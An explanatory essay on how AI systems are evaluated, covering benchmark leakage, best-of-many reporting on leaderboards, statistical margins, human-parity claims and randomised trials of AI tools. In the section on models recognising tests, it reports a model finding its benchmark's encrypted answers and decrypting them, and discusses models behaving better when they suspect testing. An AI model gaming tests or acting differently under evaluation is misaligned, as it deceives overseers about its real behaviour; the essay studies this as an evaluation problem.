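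The questions are also not fully secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies don't usually train on such material, but they kept extra problems in reserve in case GSM1k leaked. They also committed to publishing the set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 per cent. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps the questions private while the scores matter most and lets outsiders check them later. The old contests similarly published their tests after use.

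Private tests may not stay useful longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak.

### The best of many attempts

A developer can also get an inflated score without any leak, by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best result. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of all possible questions of some kind correctly, and the test has 500 of them. The standard error of its score is

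√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer has ten equally good versions. By chance, some will score higher than others on these 500 questions. On average, the highest of ten independent chance errors is about 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring version should appear about 2.8 points better than it is.

| Equally good versions tested | Average score of the best one |
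|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 82.8 |
| 50 | 84.0 |

The effect is often smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from ten versions drops to 1.9 points. The developer can measure the winner's real ability by testing it on 500 new questions, where its score should average 80 again.

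In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that companies were choosing among versions in this way on Chatbot Arena. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. It also identified 10 private versions from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

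LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test several versions and that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. They are right about the margin, which was about 20 points either way for each copy. They estimated that choosing the best of 50 identical versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

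A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high. The larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation, and the paper reports their size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

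*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note on that simulation, objects that the simulation combines luck with real differences between versions, and argues that a benchmark should help a developer find its best model. This is a good answer if the version that does best in the arena is also the best for users. But voters reward length and a pleasant tone as well as correct answers, so the winner of 27 versions may just be the one that best suits the voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and differed from the model that people could download.

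Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the operators' first reply missed the main problem. If a company can test dozens of versions and publish only one score, readers can't tell how many versions it tested. The operators later promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its published score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the luck from that score but doesn't reveal the others.

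The two sides also disagree about training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, because their models appeared in so many comparisons. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the operators run the arena and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

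### Evidence from re-collected tests

If repeated testing distorted scores badly, the systems at the top of an old leaderboard should do much worse on a new test of the same kind. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) checked this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* for SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers had been submitting systems to its leaderboard for almost four years. Miller's team collected new paragraphs from Wikipedia, had crowd workers write questions under nearly the same instructions, and tested more than 100 of the submitted systems on the new questions.

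The average F1 score differed by only 1.5 points between the old and new tests, and the systems ranked in nearly the same order. The pattern was similar in image recognition. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of test images for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

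These results fit the arithmetic above. The best SQuAD systems in 2020 scored more than 40 points above the first one, so an error of two or three points could hardly change the overall order, though it could easily change which of two close systems came first. SQuAD's test answers were also hidden, so teams learned only their scores. We can therefore conclude little from these results about benchmarks whose answers are in the training data.

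The systems' scores dropped when the kind of text changed, by an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People's scores dropped by no more than 3.0 on any of these. Years of repeated testing had made far less difference to the systems' scores than moving from Wikipedia to product reviews did.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies why benchmarks have driven progress despite such faults. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In 2015 he and Avrim Blum proposed a simple protection against repeated testing, a leaderboard that shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the team can't build on small gains that may be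 due to luck.

### Chance and paired comparisons

Even when one version is tested once and fairly, its score has a margin of error. If a model scores 80 per cent on 500 questions, the 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.5 points, so its real accuracy could plausibly be from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 questions.

Suppose Model A gets 82 per cent and Model B gets 78. If each answered a different set of 500 questions, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if they answered the same questions, the evaluator can make a *paired comparison*, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour A as B.

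| | Mostly the same mistakes | Mostly different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 40 | 80 |
| Only B right | 20 | 60 |
| A's lead | 4 points | 4 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the models were equal | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 9 |

A leads by the same amount in both columns, but that lead is good evidence that A is better only when the models mostly make the same mistakes. An evaluator who has only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

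In 1989, Larry Gillick and Stephen Cox recommended McNemar's test to speech researchers for comparing recognisers that handle one word at a time. In continuous speech, one mistake often causes another in the next word, so treating the errors as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Gillick and Cox instead divided continuous speech into longer segments whose errors were roughly independent, and compared the number of errors each recogniser made in each segment.

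BLEU needed a different solution because it isn't an average of separate sentence scores, so the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply. In 2004 Philipp Koehn proposed *bootstrap resampling*, which takes repeated samples from the test set itself. For a test of 500 sentences, it works as follows:

1. A program draws 500 sentences at random from the test set, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
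2. It calculates both systems' BLEU scores on this sample.
3. It repeats these steps 1,000 times and counts how often each system wins.

If one system wins on at least 950 of 1,000 resampled test sets, Koehn concludes with 95 per cent confidence that it is better. He found that such methods could sometimes confirm a difference with as few as 300 sentences. But if BLEU scores the worse system higher, resampling will give high confidence in the wrong conclusion.

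*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, extends these methods for language models. It recommends publishing standard errors, comparing models question by question, and having a model answer each question several times, because its answers can vary between attempts. Miller also warns about related questions. If a test has ten questions on each of 50 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten wrong, so the test provides less evidence than 500 unrelated questions would. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same passage, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.4 points. Miller found that accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests.

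Testing on many benchmarks also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent tests, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5 per cent level. Dhar and colleagues list failing to correct for this among the known ways language researchers overstate their results. Evaluators can require stronger evidence on each test, or decide in advance which test will count.

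### Results that nobody can repeat

A standard error accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for other things that might change if someone repeated the experiment. This matters most for human ratings. In 2023 Anya Belz and colleagues reviewed five years of human evaluations in NLP and estimated that other researchers could repeat only 5 per cent of them from the published information. With the original authors' help, the figure rose to about 20 per cent. The rest lacked essential details or could not be repeated for other reasons. When researchers did repeat an evaluation, the scores and conclusions often differed from the originals.

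In a related study that year, Belz and many colleagues chose a set of experiments to repeat. They found that all but one had flaws serious enough to make them doubt whether a repetition would mean much. These findings show that readers usually have no way to check a human evaluation's conclusion, though they don't show that most such conclusions are wrong. Even with nearly the same instructions, different raters can produce a different ranking, as happened when Popov's team re-rated translations from WMT.

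Automatic tests are easier to repeat, but only if the model still exists. Reiter points out that companies keep changing the models they offer online, so an experiment on GPT-4 in January might give different results in July. He reviewed a paper that used a version of GPT-3 he could no longer find, so even the authors could not have repeated the experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open model, but reviewers may then complain that they didn't test the best systems.

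### Models that recognise a test

A speech recogniser in a DARPA contest processed the test recordings like any others, because it had no information about contests. Language models' training data includes text about benchmarks and safety tests, and the models sometimes write that they are probably being tested. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was working on and decrypted the answers with a password it found in public code.

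This is a serious problem for tests of how a model behaves. If a new model breaks a rule in fewer tests than the model it replaced, we can't tell from the lower rate alone whether it is safer or whether it recognises more of the tests and behaves better when it does.

Hidden test sets don't solve this problem. They prevent a model from learning the answers in advance, but a model can recognise a brand-new question as a test from its style, for instance if it involves an invented company, an unusually tidy set of files and an obvious temptation to break a rule. More questions don't help either. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate will be

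0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent.

With 10,000 secret questions, the evaluator would get a very precise estimate of 2.8 per cent, while users experienced 10 per cent. Counting how often the model mentions a test corrects only part of this error, because the model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, and can describe the same task in several ways to see whether the results change. They can also compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, though for most models only the developer has those records.

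## Comparing machines with people

An error rate of 5 per cent is easier to interpret when compared with the error rate of a person who did the same task. Evaluators therefore often include people in a test, and a developer whose system matches them may announce *human parity*. But the human score depends on the evaluator's decisions: which people take part, what instructions and aids they have, how long they may work, which material they get and who judges the results.

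Suppose a company compares its program with people at translating the German maintenance manual. A bilingual student with an hour and no dictionary might confuse two kinds of valve. A technical translator with a day, a glossary and a colleague to check the draft probably wouldn't. The same output from the program could be as good as the student's translation and worse than the translator's. The company could also affect the result by picking an easy chapter, or judges who know no German and can't notice the wrong valve.

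### Listeners and speech recognisers

In the 1990s machines were so far behind people in speech recognition that choices about how to compare the two seldom changed the conclusion. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, collected the lowest published error rates for machines and people on six sets of recordings.

| Material | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (strings with an error) | 0.009% | 0.72% |
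| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% |
| Sentences from 1,000 words, with no help from grammar | 2% | 17% |
| Business news read aloud into a good microphone | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |
| Keywords in telephone conversations (share missed) | 7.4% | 31.1% |

The gap widened in poor conditions. With a cheap microphone, the machine's error rate on business news rose to about 24 per cent, while the listeners' rate stayed below 1 per cent.

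Both columns make performance look better than it was. The machine column uses the best recogniser for each task, and no single machine could have produced all six results. The listeners could often replay a recording, and experimenters corrected the listeners' spelling of names. For the business news, the human figure comes from a majority vote among three listeners. Individual listeners got 1.9 per cent of the words wrong, and the vote reduced this to 0.5 per cent over all the microphones.

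The choice of listeners also affected the comparison. In another test, native English speakers got 2.6 per cent of the words in *Wall Street Journal* sentences wrong, and Dutch listeners got 7.4 per cent. One recogniser got 5.2 per cent wrong on the sentences read by Americans. Its developers could have claimed that it beat people by comparing it only with the Dutch listeners.

### Two human error rates for the same calls

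By 2016 the gap was small enough for these decisions to determine the result. That October, Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in transcribing telephone conversations. They used a NIST test from 2000 with two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which people talk to friends and family. To get a human score, they put the recordings through Microsoft's ordinary transcription process, in which one person typed a transcript and another corrected it.

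George Saon and colleagues at IBM measured human performance again in 2017. They had three people transcribe the calls independently and a fourth check the transcripts, then reported the best of the three results.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, according to Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, according to IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
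| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system did better than Microsoft's on both parts, yet IBM concluded that machines had not reached parity. Both human figures are useful. Microsoft's estimates what a customer would get from a routine transcription service, and IBM's is closer to what careful people can do. A company deciding whether to replace its transcription service would want Microsoft's figure, but the term "human parity" suggests IBM's.

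Microsoft reported 5.1 per cent on Switchboard later in 2017, matching the figure IBM had measured for human transcribers. But Saon's team had pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appeared in the training recordings. This gave the systems an advantage over transcribers who had never heard those voices, and probably helps explain why IBM's system came much closer to human accuracy on Switchboard than on CallHome.

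### Microsoft's claim about Chinese news

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between ratings of the machine and human translations. This definition favours small experiments, which rarely find significant differences, but Microsoft had collected a large number of ratings. Bilingual crowd workers, rating one sentence at a time, gave Microsoft's best system about the same scores as professional translations that the company had commissioned, and clearly higher scores than WMT's own reference translations.

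Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the commissioned translations. The translators judged which version was more accurate, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles.

| More accurate version | Machine | Tie | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

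On accuracy, the machine's small lead for single sentences could have been chance, but the translators' preference for the human version of whole articles was statistically significant. A program that translates each sentence separately may give the same phone service a different name each time, and only a reader of the whole article will notice the inconsistency. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version in both conditions, by 51 to 32 per cent for sentences and 50 to 22 per cent for articles. The professionals' verdict on accuracy therefore depended on context, but they disagreed with Microsoft's crowd workers about fluency even without it.

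Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half the "Chinese" sentences came from English articles that translators had put into Chinese for WMT. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to follow the structure of the source language, so it is easier to translate back. Toral's judges ranked the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations only for sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between human and machine translations than bilingual judges who were not translators.

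Microsoft's finding was probably sound for the test it ran, but the announcement applied it to Chinese news in general, and the retests showed that it did not hold that widely. Professional translators vary a good deal, as Graham points out in *Assessing Natural Language Processing*, so even a fair win over one of them doesn't show that a system is better than translators in general. She recommends giving several people the same material as the machine and not telling the judges which outputs are human.

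### Human scores on language-understanding suites

The human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE were even less reliable. DeBERTa passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE in 2021 by 90.3 to 89.8. In 2023, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues found that people and systems had often answered different sets of questions in such comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, systems answered more than 3,000 and people answered 100. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 points, so a system could pass or miss the human score on such a task by chance.

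Tedeschi's team also noted that many benchmark papers give little information about who the people tested were, how much they earned or how they prepared. In SuperGLUE, most were online workers who had seen a few practice examples, whereas the systems had trained on up to hundreds of thousands. The training labels came largely from annotators like those who had labelled the test, so a system could learn their habits and repeat their mistakes, while a careful person new to the task would be marked wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect label.

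The human score on a test can differ by 20 points depending on who takes it. On HANS, which tests whether systems are misled by words that two sentences share, online workers scored 76 per cent and linguists 97 per cent. A system that scored 85 per cent would have beaten the online workers but trailed the linguists.

### Translation since 2024

WMT now meets the main objections to Microsoft's 2018 test. In 2025 every source text was originally written in the source language, professional agencies prepared the human translations, and raters saw each passage within its document. The human translations reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. The year before, they had reached it in seven of 11, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024).

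The 2025 count that put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs compares it only with other machines. In Kocmi's full results, the human translation ranked above every system in four of those 14 pairs. In direct comparisons, Gemini did as well as or better than the human translation in ten pairs and worse in five. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| From English to | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Raters |
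|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | experienced translators |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | professional translators |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | professional translators and linguists |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | linguists, researchers and students |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | online workers with good records |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | online workers with good records |

The human translation was in the top group for five of the six pairs rated by professional translators and linguists, and for one of the nine pairs with other raters. This resembles Toral's finding that professionals saw a larger gap, but the languages and translation agencies also differed between the two sets. Icelandic and Estonian, for instance, have relatively little text for training a model.

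An extra check suggests that the raters explain only part of the result. A translation researcher re-rated 40 of the Serbian documents, giving credit for passages that departed from the English to sound completely natural. The human translation rose to about the level of GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had beaten it in the official ranking, but Gemini still did clearly better.

Parity also doesn't mean that the translations are good. For Maasai, Gemini's translation scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human one 9.6. The raters agreed so little that the scores may be unreliable, but if the scores are right, both translations were practically useless.

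Results from 2022 to 2024 show that weak human translations explain some of the machines' wins. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at the WMT contests in which experts marked every error. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In the sixth earlier pair, Chinese to English, the human translation ranked 12th of 16, which suggests a poor translation more than excellent machines. In 2024, the two human translations from English to German ranked sixth and ninth of 19. Experts found errors in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair.

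The rank of the human version can change even when the texts and translations stay the same. This happened when Popov and colleagues had WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian translations rated again. The ratings from each group of raters yielded an overall score and a weighted count of errors.

| Rank of the human translation out of eight | Overall score | Error count |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters | 3rd | 1st |
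| In-house evaluators | 3rd | 4th |
| Professional translators | 1st | 3rd |

A developer could truthfully report from these ranks that people had won or lost, depending on the column. The leading scores were often too close to separate, so the ranks don't show that any group was wrong.

WMT (2026) encouraged translators to prepare references by correcting machine output, and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. A corrected machine translation is a realistic standard, because many professional translators now work this way, but it doesn't show what a person would have written alone.

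*In the Blind* includes one contest team's early analysis of the 2026 ratings. Translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average rating. Corrected machine translations ranked eighth when the team averaged over passages and second when it averaged over documents. Each spoken document counted as one passage, so speech made up a fifth of the team's own rated passages but two-thirds of its documents.

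These ranks are rough because not every system translated the same passages. A better comparison uses the team's own machine-made entry as a baseline. On shared passages, fresh human translations scored 5.7 points above it and corrected ones 5.8 points. The six strongest machine systems scored an average of 5.9 points above it, though over more languages. By this measure, the best machines and the human translations were about level. The ratings also give little support to the GPT-4.1 mini judge's ranking, which had placed fresh human translations far below corrected ones.

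Critics of machine translation could still argue that averages hide rare, serious mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues note that the public still considers machine translation unreliable, possibly because one critical failure is enough to destroy trust. That is a good reason to measure serious mistakes separately. But the objections from 2018 no longer justify dismissing the machines' results, because WMT has changed its test to address them and the systems are different. Citing the 2018 retests against a 2026 system repeats Microsoft's error of applying a result to conditions the experiment didn't cover.

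### Doctors and forecasters

In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) reports a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time and the physicians 36 per cent.

The physicians could use reference materials, which addresses an objection to an earlier version of the study. In the 2025 version, Microsoft barred physicians from consulting search engines, books or colleagues, and they got 20 per cent of the journal's cases right. Access to reference materials may explain much of the improvement, but the physicians and cases may also have differed.

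The choice of generalist physicians still favours the machine. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and a real patient with such an illness would probably see several specialists. But the unusual cases can't explain the whole gap, because the system also led on more typical emergency cases, by 80 to 47 per cent. Leads of 33 and 47 points are also much harder to overturn than the tiny differences behind the early parity claims. The study is strong evidence that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than a generalist working alone. It did not test the system against a team of specialists, or whether it can examine a frightened patient who leaves out an important symptom.

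Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems. People and machines answer the same questions about future events, so the answers can't leak, and the outcomes show who was right. AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that September. No AI system had won it before. But anyone can enter the contest, so winning it doesn't necessarily mean beating the best professionals, and luck can affect the order of the leaders.

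A separate Metaculus comparison used a stronger human team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

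## Measuring whether a system helps its users

A system that diagnoses simulated cases better than a physician may still fail to help patients, for example if doctors ignore its advice or have no time to type in the details it needs. To find out, evaluators need an extrinsic evaluation, which measures the system's effect on users. ALPAC's studies of reading speed and cost were an early example, and PARADISE later predicted users' satisfaction. Most researchers, however, have continued to test the output itself.

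### The system in its setting

*Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Spärck Jones, 1993), later expanded into a book, set out a general way to design evaluations. Its main term was the *set-up*, meaning a system together with the people and circumstances of its use. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a workshop report that quotes the book, gives translation as an example. For the program alone, translation quality is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily post-editors can correct the translations is an extrinsic one. For the program and its editors together, the speed of producing a finished translation becomes intrinsic, and whether the finished text is good enough for some purpose, such as scanning foreign research papers, is extrinsic. Evaluators therefore have to decide what they are evaluating, and for what purpose, before choosing a measure.

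The evaluator also needs something to compare the system with, ideally whatever people would use without it. In *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994), Spärck Jones showed why this can be difficult, using an imaginary program that gives architecture students houses to design and answers their typed questions. To find out whether the program speeds up learning, a department should compare students who have it with similar students who don't. She supposed that this would be impractical, and used the times of the previous year's best students instead.

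Testing whether typed English worked better than menus would take even more effort. Somebody would have to build a menu version that covered the same concepts, train substitute students, give them one version or the other, and have judges rate the house plans. This would produce only one comparison, and it wouldn't show which part of the language component had helped.

Spärck Jones thought the DARPA contests of her day, including ATIS, paid too little attention to whether systems helped their users. The organisers assumed, without showing it, that a system with a better score would also be more useful in practice.

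### Letters to 2,553 smokers

A few years later a team at the University of Aberdeen ran a full trial of this kind. Their program, STOP, wrote letters urging people to give up smoking. A smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire, and the program used rules from experts on smoking to choose and adapt the text. It first sorted smokers into seven categories by how soon they intended to stop and whether their reasons for stopping outweighed their reasons for smoking. It then used their individual answers, so a woman who smoked to cope with stress and feared putting on weight, for example, got paragraphs on both.

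The team invited 7,427 patients from six general practices to take part, and randomly divided the 2,553 who did into three groups. The first group received STOP's tailored letters. The second received a fixed letter, which was essentially what the program produced from a blank questionnaire, tidied up by hand. The third received only a note thanking them for taking part.

Six months later, 154 people said that they had stopped smoking. The team asked them for saliva samples to test for traces of nicotine, and could confirm only 89 of the claims. Not all the others had lied, since 33 had started smoking again before a nurse could take a sample. The team counted everyone but the confirmed 89 as smokers, including those who never replied (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001, *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*).

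| | People | Confirmed as having stopped | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 | 3.5% | 2.3–4.7% |
| Fixed letter | 846 | 37 | 4.4% | 3.0–5.8% |
| Thank-you note only | 850 | 22 | 2.6% | 1.5–3.7% |

The tailored letters did no better than the fixed one. The tailored group happened to include more heavy smokers, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusion. Even the benefit of the fixed letter over no letter was uncertain, though Lennox and colleagues considered it well worth having at an estimated cost of no more than £89 for each extra person who stopped smoking.

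The fixed letter was the most important part of the design. If the team had compared the tailored letters only with the thank-you note, they would have seen quit rates of 3.5 per cent against 2.6 and might have thought the program was promising. The saliva tests were also important because people's own reports could be unreliable. Among those who had received no advice and answered the follow-up questionnaire, about a fifth said they remembered getting a letter about stopping smoking.

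An evaluator who measured only whether people remembered or kept their letters would have concluded that STOP's tailoring worked. Among people who answered, 64 per cent of those sent a tailored letter remembered it, compared with 46 per cent of those sent the fixed letter, and more of them had kept it.

### What the team could and could not learn

Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (2001), considered four explanations for the result:

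- The content of such a letter may hardly matter, because what moves people is hearing from their doctor at all.
- Tailoring may work only with far more information than a questionnaire provides. In a pilot study, one mother said that a child's tantrums had ended her last attempt to stop.
- The team may have built a poor system. STOP gave practical tips on how to stop in only about a third of its letters, following a standard theory of when smokers are ready for them, while everyone with the fixed letter got such tips.
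- The tailored letters may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, in numbers too small for the trial to detect.

The trial could not separate these explanations. This was a serious problem for anyone trying to build a better version of STOP, though it mattered little to a health service deciding whether to buy it. The team got clearer guidance on improving the system from small, cheap tests, such as one that compared methods of fitting the text onto four pages.

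As the last explanation implies, the trial's failure to find tailored letters better than the fixed letter does not show that the two were equally effective. From the figures in the table, the true effect of tailoring could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.7 percentage points worse than the fixed letter to 1 point better. Later trials narrowed this range. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a review of 25 trials with 28,189 people, in which tailored materials raised the chance of stopping smoking by about 31 per cent. The evidence was strongest for comparisons with no materials, but it also suggested some advantage over standard ones. Reviews like this are reliable only if researchers also publish their failures, and Reiter and colleagues complained that hardly anyone in their field did.

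### One paper in a thousand

Two decades later, Ehud Reiter, who had led STOP's development, counted the papers that had followed the example. For *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2025), he searched the titles and abstracts of the 105,850 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for terms such as "deployed", "A/B test" and "clinical trial". He checked the 537 matches and found 41 that gave figures for the effect of a system in real use. He also read through one conference's industry papers and found four more that his search terms had missed.

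That makes 45 papers, or 0.04 per cent. Because the search had missed four of the ten relevant papers at that conference, Reiter estimated the real share at about 0.1 per cent, and probably between 0.05 and 0.2. His best estimate may be too high, since adjusting for that rate of misses gives about 0.06 per cent. Only 14 of the 45 papers described the study in at least half a page with a table or figure, and only one, the STOP paper, reported a clinical trial.

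The most common design, used in 37 papers, was the *A/B test*, in which a website randomly shows visitors one of two versions. In one 2016 paper, an online shop randomly assigned 88,106 visitors to see customer reviews translated by either a general translation program or one adapted to the shop. The adapted program raised the rate of purchases by 8.7 per cent, an effect that BLEU cannot measure.

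Reiter says such studies are rare partly because they take time and money, and usually a partner willing to put the system into use. Companies have fewer of these problems, and 71 per cent of the papers came from conference tracks for industry. He also blames the culture of the field. Students don't learn how to run these studies, and researchers trained in the common task method expect to test every system on the same test set, which is hardly possible when each system has its own users. He doesn't want every paper to include a trial, and much of the field's work is theoretical. The count also leaves out trials in medical journals. But even with generous allowances for these points, the field has very little evidence about the benefits of its products.

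### Designing a study now

Randomly assigning people to use a system or go without it is the best way to avoid comparing different kinds of people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the programmers who adopted AI tools early were already far more productive than their colleagues. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, that difference would have looked like an effect of the tools.

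The evaluators also have to choose the outcome in advance, check it independently if they can, and recruit enough people. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. The constant gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. STOP's planners hoped to detect a rise from 8 to 13 per cent, for which the formula gives 585 people per group. But far fewer people stopped than they had expected. To detect a difference as small as the one between the tailored and fixed letters, they would have needed more than 7,000 per group.

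Outcomes that vary on a scale, such as the time a task takes, usually require fewer people, but sometimes still require many. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen programmers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, but even with 4,867 programmers in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 6 to 46 per cent.

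The model changes that make old experiments hard to repeat can also happen halfway through a study, a problem the STOP team didn't have. If evaluators can't use a fixed copy of an open model, they can ask the AI company to keep one version available. If it won't, they should record which version each person used and keep assigning people at random, so that a change of model doesn't coincide with a change in who is using it. For their study of one company, He and colleagues had records of who used AI and how much, but not of which model they used. Three important models came out during the study, and the researchers could not separate the effects of better models from those of other changes at the company in those months.

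### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from mature open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not distort the comparison much.

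The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had. This is a strong reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The result may depend on the kind of project. At the company He and colleagues studied, programmers who adopted AI then submitted about 44 per cent more work to code repositories created since 2022. They submitted only 12 per cent more to older ones, and that increase could have been due to chance.

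METR began a follow-up later that year with more programmers and newer tools, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. In early 2026, METR reported that these problems made the results unreliable and likely to understate AI's benefit, so it decided to change the study's design.

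A randomised trial works only as long as people will accept either condition. He et al. faced a similar shortage, with only 36 of the company's programmers still working without AI after the last major model release in their study.

### More code, and a little more software

In June 2025 that company's chief technology officer told the programmers to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each programmer got accepted. He and colleagues followed 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

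The researchers estimated how much of this was due to AI by comparing each programmer's output before and after the programmer adopted it, then subtracting the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose about 12 per cent when a programmer started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once, so the researchers could not tell whether it came from AI. Their estimate is uncertain because productive programmers may use AI more, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

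The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so programmers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews filled the gap. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal slower damage. The study also did not measure what customers gained from the extra code.

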